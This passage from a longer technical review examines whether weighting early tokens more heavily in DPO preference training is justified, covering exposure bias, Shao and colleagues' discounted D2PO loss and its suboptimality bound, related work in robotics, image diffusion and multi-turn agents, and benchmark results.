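Arora and colleagues then measured the growth of errors in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in a version with 117 million parameters. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each text up to a length of 512. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the expert. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, and its excess over the lower limit depended on how the program picked tokens:

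| Decoding method | Excess error (%) | Repeated four-token sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61 | 90 |
| Beam search, which keeps five candidate texts | 70 | 81 |
| Plain sampling | 39 | 19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2, which is more random | 25 | 16 |

These excesses are far below the worst case. The upper limit is $T$ times the lower one, which for texts of several hundred tokens allows an excess of tens of thousands of per cent. Errors did spread in GPT-2, but a single error rarely ruined the rest of the text. The decoding method also changed the excess without changing the error per step, so part of the problem can be addressed outside training. The expert was a small language model, whose predictions on repetitive text are doubtful.

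He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found almost no accumulation of errors. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia text and let it continue either human-written prefixes or its own. If errors accumulated, the continuations of human text would be better, and their advantage would grow with the length of the prefix. For prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, using human text instead of the model's own changed five automatic scores for quality and diversity by at most 0.8%, and only one of these differences, in a diversity score, rose slightly with length. When they shuffled the words of the human prefixes, one of the quality scores showed a gap of 6% to 10%, so the method could detect damage. Even then, the model recovered as it kept writing.

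The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because He and colleagues used plain sampling, and Arora and colleagues also found less error accumulation with plain sampling than with greedy decoding. Both studies used small models and encyclopaedic text. Neither measured final answers, and a model may recover its grammar and topic after an error but still support a wrong answer to the end.

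The theory has also moved on. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) replaces the simple count of mistakes with log loss, the loss that language models minimise in basic training. For experts who always act the same way in the same situation, its analysis starts from the bound

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences, which is zero if the two are identical. On the right, $n$ is the number of example sequences, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length $T$ doesn't appear, so longer sequences loosen the bound only if they require a larger set of policies. People don't write deterministically, so the result is no guarantee for language models. But the log loss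 here weights every step equally and controls the error over the whole sequence.

Exposure bias arises from the texts a model has learned from, regardless of token position. The direct remedy is to train the model on text it would write itself, such as on-policy preference data, whereas weighting tokens by position leaves the training text unchanged.

### Certainty at the start of a response

Shao and colleagues plotted the probability of each token against its position, averaged over 1,000 samples. It rose along the response, reaching about 0.9. They infer that late tokens have little left to gain and that further improvement is more likely to come from early ones. (Their introduction states that early tokens have much lower uncertainty, which is the opposite of what their plot shows.)

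Xiao and colleagues found matching curves on UltraFeedback's test set. When a model wrote its own responses to the prompts, entropy was highest over the first tokens and fell as context accumulated. In the dataset's responses, early tokens had much lower log-probabilities than the average token. Yang and colleagues' branching factor also falls along the response, which is consistent with both results.

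But high entropy at the start of a response does not mean that the model tends to choose bad openings. If it gives "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here" a probability of 0.3 each, all three may lead to equally good answers. A late token can also be a mistake even when the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

Earlier training may also have removed much of the uncertainty, since alignment sharply narrows the choice of openings. Writing out a chain of reasoning extends this narrowing to later positions, according to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which incorporates the work of Yang and colleagues. The opening may therefore be nearly fixed before a developer applies DPO to an aligned model, at least in text the model itself generates.

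### What a prefix does to the rest of the response

For chat answers, the most direct evidence that early tokens matter comes from an experiment by Xiao and colleagues. They define the quality of a prefix as the average score of the complete responses that grow from it:

$$Q(y_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<k})}\big[r(x,\; y_{<k}\oplus z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a continuation written by a model $\pi$, the sign ⊕ joins the two pieces, and $r$ is the score from a reward model. They drew 1,000 pairs at random from UltraFeedback's training set and cut both responses after $k$ tokens. Two models, Zephyr and a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, wrote several continuations of each prefix, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the results. The quality gap between preferred and rejected prefixes appeared very early. It grew with $k$, but by less and less, until it was almost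 flat.

The same model continues both prefixes, so the gap in final score reflects the effect of the prefixes themselves. This makes the experiment stronger evidence than a comparison of finished responses. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a response obtains most of its reward in the early steps.

Several features of the set-up limit that conclusion. ArmoRM scores complete texts, so the curve shows how early the expected score diverges but not which tokens caused the divergence. Averaging may also hide late changes. If the preferred response improves near the end in half the pairs and deteriorates in the other half, the average gap stays flat. The responses in UltraFeedback come from models of very different ability, whose styles may differ from the first sentence onward, so two samples from one model may take longer to diverge.

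Even a perfect estimate of the quality gap measures only how much an opening can affect the score. The best training weight also depends on how often the model still gets the opening wrong and how reliably the labels can correct it. Suppose a good opening is worth nine points and a good body one point. If the model already opens well in 99% of its responses but gets the body right in only half, perfect openings would add 0.09 points on average, while perfect bodies would add 0.5.

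Studies of reasoning models also show that beginnings affect what follows. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) examines the first token of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model nearly always began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and the average length of the reasoning varied with the token. The difference persisted when the researchers forced the model to begin with each of the four tokens on every question, so the first token itself affected the length. This effect on length does not establish that the first token also affects whether the answer is correct.

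*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first reasoning step led to a wrong answer, the final answer was also likely to be wrong, particularly on complex problems. But a difficult question can cause both errors, so this correlation doesn't prove that the first error caused the second.

### Whether equal weights neglect the opening

The dependence of later tokens on earlier ones is not in itself an objection to equal weights, because each token's log-probability is already conditional on everything before it. By the chain rule, only the unweighted sum of these log-probabilities equals the log-probability of the whole response.

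Suppose the reference model answers a question "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, then gives an explanation that fits the answer. Let "Yes" earn a reward of 1 and "No" a reward of 0, whatever the explanation, and set β to 0.5. The optimal policy gives "Yes" a probability of 88%, so the log-ratio is 0.57 for "Yes" and −1.43 for "No". The log-ratio is zero at every later token because the reward does not depend on the explanation. With enough data, ordinary DPO would therefore put the entire change on the first token without extra weight there, and unequal weights can even change which policy minimises the loss.

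Xiao and colleagues object to how DPO behaves before it reaches its optimum. The loss requires only a large margin between whole responses, so training can succeed while the openings of the preferred and rejected responses still score about the same. They add that early tokens have low log-probabilities, which the many later tokens dilute in the average. This second point carries less weight for DPO, which subtracts the reference model's log-probability at each token, so every token's term starts at zero however unlikely the token is.

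Their concern about the margin is more serious, especially for rejected responses. In a preferred response, the amount a token's log-ratio can rise is limited because its probability can't exceed 1. The rise is at most 1.2 from a probability of 0.3, and at most 0.1 from 0.9. In a rejected response, log-ratios can fall without limit. The model can therefore build a large margin by making a few late tokens of the rejected response extremely improbable, while still beginning its own answers as before. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on token weights, likewise observes that DPO penalises the tokens of a rejected response equally, whether or not they caused the rejection. However, the tokens that caused it can appear anywhere in the response, so this criticism doesn't specifically support giving early tokens more weight.

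Equal weights also give the opening some emphasis, because unlikely tokens receive larger gradients. If the first ten tokens of a 300-token response each have a probability of 0.3 and the rest 0.9, their gradients on the raw scores are 0.7 and 0.1 respectively. The first ten tokens make up 3% of the response but receive 19% of the total gradient (7 of 36 units). With position weights of $0.98^t$, their share rises to 61%. Ordinary DPO therefore already gives the opening more gradient than its length alone would, though the later tokens still receive more in total. Adding position weights requires evidence that this emphasis is too small.

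### When the deciding difference comes late

Some pairs of responses differ only near the end. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem may set up the same equation and differ only in the last line, where one has a mistake. The tokens before the first difference have equal log-ratios in both responses, so they cancel in the margin under any position weight. With γ = 0.98, the largest weights therefore go to terms that cancel, while a first difference at position 100 has a weight of only 0.13 and later tokens have even less.

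Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one, may not be applicable where the decisive signal comes at the end, such as in a final numerical answer. They add that developers rarely use direct alignment methods for such tasks. When a model responds to a harmful request, by contrast, the first few words usually determine whether it refuses or complies.

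In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured when solutions go wrong. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one correct and one incorrect solution and had the model finish each solution 32 times from each token. After four tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached the right answer in 85.7% of attempts from the correct solutions and 86.1% from the incorrect ones. The rates stayed similar up to about the sixteenth token, then separated. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate from correct solutions rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% after 512 tokens, while the rate from incorrect solutions fell substantially.

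For a preference pair made of one correct and one incorrect solution, the first 16 tokens would thus give almost no information about which is better, yet with γ = 0.98 they would receive 28% of the total weight of a long response. Ji's figures don't contradict the finding in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, because a whole reasoning step can extend well past 16 tokens. They concern the restatement of the problem and the start of the solution, before the model has calculated much. "Early" can mean the first sentence or the first hundred tokens, and a steep decay weights these very differently.

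Despite this result, Ji and colleagues recommend training on the opening of a solution. They sample one solution per question from the model itself and fine-tune the model on only the first tokens, without checking whether the solution is correct. The prefix has 8 tokens for Llama, 32 for Qwen and 128 for a DeepSeek model that reasons at length. They argue that different solutions to a question often share an opening, so one prefix represents many solutions, and that most errors come after the prefix. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

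| Model and training questions | Before training (%) | After training on full solutions (%) | After training mostly on prefixes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PRM | 36.2 | 36.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, PRM | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, U-Hard | 51.4 | 51.3 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, U-Hard | 57.2 | 56.4 | 61.6 |

Prefix training also came close to rejection sampling, which draws 16 solutions per question and trains on one that reached the right answer. With the PRM questions, both methods brought Qwen to 52.6%, but rejection sampling generated 51.7 million tokens and prefix training 0.6 million.

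The gains with the U-Hard questions depend heavily on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Qwen solved eight of them after prefix training and five after training on full solutions, and this accounts for nearly 80% of the difference between the averages. The title also overstates the method. Ji and colleagues trained on the full solution for one question in ten so that the model wouldn't forget how to finish an answer, and accuracy fell when they used a smaller share. The DeepSeek model's full solutions to the U-Hard questions averaged 3,440 tokens, so that tenth of the questions supplied roughly three quarters of its training tokens.

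Prefix training also does not show that openings separate good responses from bad ones. It uses no rejected responses, and the rollouts indicate that right and wrong solutions have similar openings. A simpler explanation for why it works is that most errors in an unchecked solution occur in the later part, so cutting that part removes bad examples. DPO already has a label that marks one response as worse, and for mathematics the information behind that label is mostly in the part that prefix training discards.

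### Limited data and uncertain credit

Defenders of early weights argue, reasonably, that even if equal weights give the right optimum, nobody trains to the optimum. Data are limited, and the labels don't identify which tokens decided the preference, so training also changes the probabilities of tokens that had no bearing on it. If the deciding tokens usually come early, reducing the weight of later tokens removes more noise than information, and the model may learn better from limited data even if the weighted objective is slightly wrong.

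Suppose that ten tokens of a 300-token response each contribute one unit of signal, while all 300 contribute independent noise with a standard deviation of one unit. With equal weights, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10/√300, or 0.58. With weights of $0.98^t$, the ratio roughly triples to 1.82 if the ten tokens come first, but falls to 0.005, less than a hundredth of the equal-weight value, if they come last. Giving early tokens more weight is therefore a good choice only for data in which they nearly always determine the label, and it does harm when the final tokens often do.

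Shao and colleagues formalise the reply. They derive an upper bound on how far a policy trained with a discount factor γ falls short of the best policy when all rewards count fully. One part of the bound shrinks as γ approaches 1, because training ignores less of the later reward. Another part grows, because the policy's errors add up over more steps. They conclude that the best value of γ is below 1. That doesn't follow from the opposite trends alone, since for a policy close enough to the optimum the bound is lowest at γ = 1. But the bound correctly shows that a discount can help when a policy's errors are large and does more harm than good when they are small. In their tests, values of γ slightly above 1, which favour late tokens, did worse than ordinary DPO.

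The reply supports giving early tokens more weight only where position is a good guide to which tokens decided the label. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises position-based weights as heuristics that lack robustness, and proposes weights that depend on the response's content. This criticism is strongest for mixed datasets, because a position-based rule gives the same weights to a pair in which one response refuses at the first word and to a pair in which one response gets the last digit wrong.

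## What a position weight does to the objective

Position weights change which policy minimises the DPO loss and how fast training approaches that policy at each token. For the weight $\gamma^t$, both effects follow from one small change to the token-level derivation of DPO, which Shao and colleagues set out in an appendix.

### The discounted loss, step by step

In the token-level derivation, the value $Q^*$ of choosing a token includes the full value of the state that follows. Shao and colleagues put a discount factor in front of that last term:

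$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The value of a finished response is still zero. A reward that arrives $k$ tokens later now counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, and so does a later penalty. The optimal policy has the same form as before, $\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t))/\beta}$. Taking its logarithm and inserting the equation for $Q^*$ gives

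$$\beta\rho^*_t = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $\rho^*_t$ is the log-ratio of the optimal policy at position $t$. Now multiply each equation by $\gamma^t$ and add them up. For a response of three tokens, the value terms are

$$\big[\gamma V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2 V^*(s_2) - \gamma V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3 V^*(s_3) - \gamma^2 V^*(s_2)\big].$$

Everything cancels except $-V^*(s_0)$ and the value of the finished response, which is zero. The same happens at any length, so

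$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\rho^*_t.$$

The last step assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the discounted sum on the left as the score of a response. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels in the difference between their scores. Replacing the optimal model with the trained one gives the weighted loss with $w_t = \gamma^t$.

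In the printed derivation, the sum on the right starts at $t=1$, which would leave out the first and most heavily weighted token. It should start at $t=0$, because $Q^*(s_0,a_0) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_0\mid s_0)$ equals $V^*(s_0) + \beta\rho^*_0$, not just $V^*(s_0)$. The error has no consequences because the paper's final loss starts at $t=0$.

The cancellation works for any positive weights, not only exponentially decaying ones, if the discount between positions $t$ and $t+1$ is $w_{t+1}/w_t$. But each position must have the same weight in every response. If the weights decline linearly to zero at the last token, a shared opening has different weights in a short response and a long one, and no single equation of this kind covers both.

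### How fast the weights fall

The table compares ordinary DPO ($\gamma = 1$) with three discount factors that Shao and colleagues tried, counting positions from the first token of the response. The half-life is the number of tokens it takes for the weight to halve. The last column assumes a response of 305 tokens, the average length in UltraFeedback.

| γ | Half-life (tokens) | Largest possible total weight | Weight at token 100 | Weight at token 200 | Share of the first ten tokens in the total weight |
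|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 0.006 | 0.00004 | 40% |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 10% |
| 1 | none | no limit | 1 | 1 | 3% |

These small differences in γ greatly change the weights of tokens late in a response. At token 200, the weight for γ = 0.99 is more than seven times the weight for γ = 0.98 and about 3,800 times the weight for γ = 0.95.

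A limit on the total weight also limits how much a response can gain from being longer. Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of every token by 0.05. With equal weights, a 400-token response scores 20 and a 100-token response scores 5. With γ = 0.98, the scores are 2.50 and 2.17, so the gap shrinks from 15 to 0.33.

Weights can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the three tokens of a preferred response have log-ratios of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, and those of the rejected response have 0.2, 0 and −0.2. With equal weights, the sums are 0.5 and 0, so the margin is 0.5 and the model ranks the pair correctly. With γ = 0.5, the preferred response scores −0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = −0.10 and the rejected one scores 0.2 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.15. The margin is now −0.25, so the pair counts as wrongly ranked. For β = 1, the factor that sets the size of the update rises from 0.38 to 0.56. Discounting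 therefore gives more weight in training to pairs whose openings the model still ranks wrongly, and less to pairs whose openings it already ranks correctly, whatever comes after them.

Multiplying all weights by a constant has the same effect on the loss as multiplying β by that constant. Shao and colleagues' formula gives the first response token a weight of 1, but by default they start the decay at the beginning of the prompt. The prompt tokens cancel because they are the same for both responses, but a prompt of $l$ tokens still multiplies both sums by $\gamma^l$. With γ = 0.98 and β = 0.1, training then behaves as if β were 0.036 after a prompt of 50 tokens and 0.0018 after one of 200. Training does much less to keep the model close to the reference model when prompts are long, and the derivation gives no reason for this. Even when the decay starts at the response, a lower γ acts somewhat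 like a lower β because it reduces the total weight. A fair test of position weights therefore has to tune β both with and without them.

### Earlier uses of the discount

Discounted preference losses come from robotics. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, trained policies on pairs of behaviour segments, such as 64 steps of a robot arm opening a drawer. The usual model of raters scores each segment by its discounted reward. Hejna and colleagues object that if only reaching the goal earns a reward, two segments that stop short of it get the same score, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away from it. They assume instead that raters judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best policy. In terms of the advantage $A^*$ of each action,

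$$P(\tau^+\succ\tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t A^*(s^+_t,a^+_t) - \sum_t\gamma^t A^*(s^-_t,a^-_t)\Big),$$

where $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ are the two segments. In their setting the optimal advantage is a constant times $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, so the score becomes a discounted sum of log-probabilities and no separate reward model is necessary. Without a reference model, this is the same loss that Shao and colleagues use in a version of their method that drops the reference model.

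The two rater models make different predictions about robot segments but the same predictions about complete responses to one prompt. For complete responses, the cancellation above makes the discounted sum of advantages equal to the discounted sum of rewards minus $V^*(s_0)$, and $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both responses. The choice of model therefore makes no difference for chat data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the regret model with a KL term.

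Most of the robotics experiments couldn't test whether people discount at all, because a trained model supplied the labels according to the regret formula. Hejna and colleagues also ran four tests with 100 or 500 human preferences each. Their method was clearly better than two alternatives on one dataset and much worse on another, where a single person had labelled the data by rules planned in advance. They list as a limitation that the method assumes knowledge of the rater's discount factor, which "in practice would be difficult to communicate".

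The direct inspiration for early-token weighting in language models came from image generation. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it over a series of steps. The first steps set the outline of the image, and later ones fill in the details. Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, argue that people first check the shapes in an image and whether they match the prompt, and look at finer details only if those are right. They therefore assume that the quality of an image is a discounted sum of rewards over the steps. With their discount factor γ of 0.9 and 50 steps, the weight halves every 6.6 steps and is 0.006 at the last step.

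Yang and colleagues' derivation is looser than the one for text. They optimise each step for its own reward without looking ahead, which leaves a normalising constant $Z(s_t)$ at every step. Two chains pass through different states, so these constants don't cancel. Yang and colleagues show that adding a suitable function of the state to the reward gives the preferred chain the larger constant. Dropping the constants then gives a lower bound on the probability of the observed preference. The added function leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it changes each chain's discounted sum of rewards and therefore the preferences that the model predicts.

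The images improved with discounting. On a benchmark with 3,200 prompts, the average score was 30.09 with γ = 0.9 and 29.04 with no discount (γ = 1). The scoring model had also supplied the training preferences, but human judges preferred the discounted version's images in 65.1% of comparisons. However, a discount suits an image chain better than a text, because all the chain's steps work on the same picture, from coarse to fine, and all chains have the same length. The first sentence of a text answer is a finished part of the answer and seldom outlines the rest.

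*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) brought a discount to language models that act in several turns, for example by sending commands to a program and reading the results. Its method, DMPO, weights whole turns. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which trains agents on pairs of better and worse attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, gives the weight for turn $t$ of $T$. Counted from zero, it is

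$$\varphi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

For ten turns and γ = 0.9, the first turn has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06, a steeper decline than $\gamma^t$ alone would give. As γ approaches 1, the weight approaches $(T-t)/T$, the share of turns still to come, rather than the equal weights of DPO. The worst case of error accumulation supports this weight. At γ = 0, only the first turn counts. *SDPO* (2025), a paper on social agents, prints the formula without the factor $\gamma^t$, but that version would give every turn a weight of 1 at γ = 0, contrary to what the DMPO paper proves.

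*SDPO* also argues that DMPO applies the Bradley-Terry model incorrectly, normalises for length without a proper justification, and has no good reason to discount, because every pair of history and reply in a conversation is unique. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, since every prefix in ordinary text is unique too and the discounted derivation still holds. Uniqueness only makes a discount unnecessary, because the sums are finite without one.

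A more serious obstacle is that the next state in a multi-turn task includes the environment's reply, which may be random. The value after a turn then differs from the value the agent could expect before it, so the terms no longer cancel in pairs. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* states that in general no loss of this type can optimise the reinforcement learning objective exactly, and describes its own loss as a good approximation. This problem does not arise within a single response, because each token fully determines the next state.

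### Two readings of the same loss

The derivation by Shao and colleagues assumes that raters add up token rewards and give later ones less weight, at a rate set by γ. This assumption makes testable predictions. Suppose a mistake at the start of a response lowers its score by 2, so that 88% of raters prefer a version without it. With γ = 0.98, the same mistake 34 tokens later should reduce the majority to 73%, and another 34 tokens later to 62%. At token 200 it should have almost no effect on which response raters prefer. That is hard to believe of the labels in UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 graded each response as a whole, and a wrong final answer still matters after 200 tokens of working.

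The other reading leaves the reward alone and changes the penalty. Huang and colleagues start from the RLHF objective with a weight on each token's share of the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t(y)\Big].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the whole response, $\rho_t(y)$ is the log-ratio of the policy π at position $t$, and the penalty there has strength $\beta w_t$. They then repeat the steps of the DPO derivation with weighted log-probabilities in place of ordinary ones, which gives

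$$r(x,y) = \beta\sum_t w_t\,\rho^*_t + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The constant cancels between the two responses, and the result is again the weighted loss.

One step in this derivation is only approximate. In DPO, that step requires the penalty to be a KL divergence between the policy that generates the responses and another distribution. With unequal weights, the penalty no longer has that form. Huang and colleagues therefore call their solution near-optimal and note that an exact one would need dynamic programming over tokens. They bound the error in terms of the largest deviation δ of any weight from 1, the largest log-ratio $C$ and the average response length, but the bound is too loose to be useful. If the weights stay within 10% of 1, the log-ratios never exceed 0.01 and responses have 300 tokens, the bound on the total variation distance between the two policies is 1.1, although that distance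 can never exceed 1.

When the weights depend on position alone, however, the exact solution is short. Let $U_t(s)$ be the best expected result from state $s$ onwards, with $U = r(x,y)$ once the response is complete. Working backwards from the end,

$$U_t(s) = \beta w_t\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{U_{t+1}(s,a)/(\beta w_t)}, \qquad \pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(U_{t+1}(s,a)-U_t(s))/(\beta w_t)},$$

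where $(s,a)$ is the state after adding token $a$. The logarithm of the second equation is $\beta w_t\rho^*_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$. Summed over the response, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $r(x,y) - U_0(x)$. The weighted loss is therefore exact for weights that depend only on position, and the approximation matters for weights that depend on the finished response, like the attention-based weights of Huang and colleagues.

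The two readings describe the same optimisation problem. If one calls $\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ the reward of a token, the sum of these rewards is the reward for the whole response, and only the penalty still carries a discount. Labels for whole responses give information only about that sum, so one cannot distinguish the readings from preference data alone. The readings differ in how one should choose γ. If γ describes raters, one should measure it by asking them, but if it sets the strength of a penalty, it is a setting like β, and one can choose the value that works best. Shao and colleagues derive their loss from the first reading but choose γ by benchmark scores, which suits the second.

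### Slower at first, further in the end

A weaker penalty on late tokens lets them move further from the reference model, which runs against the purpose of early weighting. Suppose a response has two tokens, each either "a" or "b". The reference model gives both options equal probability at each position, β is 1, and the response earns a reward of 1 if the second token is "a" and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the optimal probability of "a" in second place is $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73. With a weight of 0.5 on the second token, the penalty there is half as strong and the optimal probability rises to $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88.

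The loss gives the same numbers. A reward difference of 1 means 73% of labels favour the response with "a". To match this percentage, the weighted difference in log-ratios must be 1, so with a weight of 0.5 the unweighted difference must be 2.

If raters discounted the second token by half, the weight would correct for it. With that discount, a token reward of 1 would produce only a 62% majority, so ordinary DPO would give "a" a probability of 0.62. The weighted loss would give 0.73, the correct probability for a token reward of 1. If raters don't discount the token, the weighted loss makes the probability too high.

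Early in training, the weight works in the opposite direction. At the first step all log-ratios are zero and the gradient on each token is proportional to its weight, so the second token moves half as fast as it would in DPO. A token with weight $w$ starts at $w$ times the usual speed and has $1/w$ times as far to go. If gradient descent could adjust the log-odds of "a" directly, with very small steps and unlimited labels, the half-weighted token would overtake the ordinary one only after the ordinary one had covered about nine tenths of its distance. A token with a weight of 0.018, as at position 200 with γ = 0.98, would take more than 20 times as long to reach DPO's optimum as DPO would take to cover nine tenths of the distance.

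In practice, a steep discount probably leaves the last part of a long response undertrained, and the greater freedom at the optimum matters more for tokens with moderate weights. But all positions in a real network share the same parameters, so an update that improves the opening also shifts later probabilities. If the late weights are tiny, the loss hardly changes even when those shifts are harmful. The per-position KL divergence of a model trained with a discount would show which effect is stronger, but Shao and colleagues plot this only for ordinary DPO.

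Huang and colleagues see the looser penalty on low-weight tokens as an advantage. They argue that high-weight tokens dominate the model's implicit reward, so a model is most likely to exploit label errors in those tokens, and a strict penalty guards against this. This argument is reasonable if the weights identify the tokens that matter. Position-based weights always apply the strict penalty to the opening and almost no penalty to the digits of a final answer.

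The weights also affect which openings the optimal policy prefers. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 2 or 0, each with probability one half under the reference model, and another always leads to a reward of 1.5. The reference model chooses between them evenly, and β is 1. With equal weights, the optimal policy picks the risky opening 48% of the time. If the later token has a weight of 0.5, the policy can favour the good continuation more strongly, and it picks the risky opening 54% of the time. Discounting the end of a response therefore favours openings whose best continuation has a high reward, on the assumption that the model will learn to write that continuation, even though the discounted tokens train most slowly.

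### The suboptimality bound

Shao and colleagues derive an upper bound on the shortfall of a trained policy π, which is how much less undiscounted reward it earns than the optimal policy. Let $H$ be the number of tokens, $R$ the largest absolute value of a token reward, and $S = 1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}$ the total weight. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the next-token distributions of the two policies, where total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

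The proof goes from the full value of the optimal policy to its discounted value, from there to the discounted value of π, and finally to the full value of π. The first and last steps ignore at most $(H-S)R$ of reward each. The middle step measures how much discounted reward π loses through its different choices of tokens, which is at most $2\varepsilon S^2R$. Together,

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; 2R\,\big[(H-S) + \varepsilon S^2\big].$$

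As γ rises from 0 to 1, $S$ rises from 1 to $H$, so the first term falls and the second grows. With ε fixed, the derivative of the bracket with respect to $S$ is $-1+2\varepsilon S$, so the bound is lowest at $S = 1/(2\varepsilon)$. The optimum between 0 and 1 that Shao and colleagues infer from these opposite trends so exists only if ε lies between $1/(2H)$ and $1/2$. If ε is below that range, the best choice is γ = 1, which is ordinary DPO, and if it is above, the best choice is γ = 0, which trains on the first token alone.

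For a response of 300 tokens, the lower limit is about 0.0017. The table gives the bound in units of $R$. The worst possible shortfall is 600$R$, which occurs when the optimal policy earns the highest reward at every token and π earns the lowest.

| ε | γ with the lowest bound | Lowest bound | Bound at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 0.005 | 0.991 | 500 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 550 | 1,800 |
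| 0.025 | 0.95 | 580 | 4,500 |

The value of 0.98 that Shao and colleagues favour corresponds to an ε of 0.01, which gives a bound of 550. This rules out only the worst 8% of the possible range. The bound guarantees very little whenever it favours a discount. At an interior minimum it equals $2R\,(H - 1/(4\varepsilon))$, and ε exceeds $1/(2H)$ there, so the bound is always more than half of the worst possible shortfall.

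The γ that minimises the upper bound also need not minimise the shortfall itself. For a given policy π, the shortfall doesn't depend on γ, because it counts every reward in full. The discount enters only as an intermediate step in the proof, so changing it tightens or loosens the bound without changing the shortfall. In training, γ matters because it changes which policy is learned, and therefore changes ε. A proof that discounting helps would have to show how ε depends on γ when labels are limited and noisy, but the theorem takes ε as given.

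## Temporal decay in DPO: the experiments

The theory doesn't determine the value of γ, so the case for a decaying weight depends on experiments. Shao and colleagues presented the main ones at ICLR 2025, using a method they call D2PO (temporal decay based DPO). Models trained with D2PO beat their main DPO baseline on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But the decay also changes how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model, and lowering β in DPO removes much of the difference in scores.

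### Set-up and main results

Shao and colleagues trained the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-NeMo 12B on both off-policy and on-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy runs, each model generated five responses to every prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response the rejected one. The main comparison used β = 0.1 for both DPO and D2PO, with batches of 128 pairs. For D2PO, they tried γ = 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and added 1.01 and 1.02 to test the effect of giving later tokens larger weights.

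The table gives the on-policy results with γ = 0.98, judged by the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate before training (%) | With DPO (%) | With D2PO (%) | Arena-Hard before training (%) | With DPO (%) | With D2PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.1 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.2 | 53.4 | 59.7 | 44.1 | 56.7 | 66.4 |
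| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 47.7 | 53.3 | 62.1 | 46.5 | 59.0 | 62.3 |

D2PO beat DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points in length-controlled win rate and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard. The leads were similar when Shao and colleagues repeated the judging with an older version of GPT-4 Turbo. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers the judge scores from 1 to 10, the two methods never differed by more than 0.2 points.

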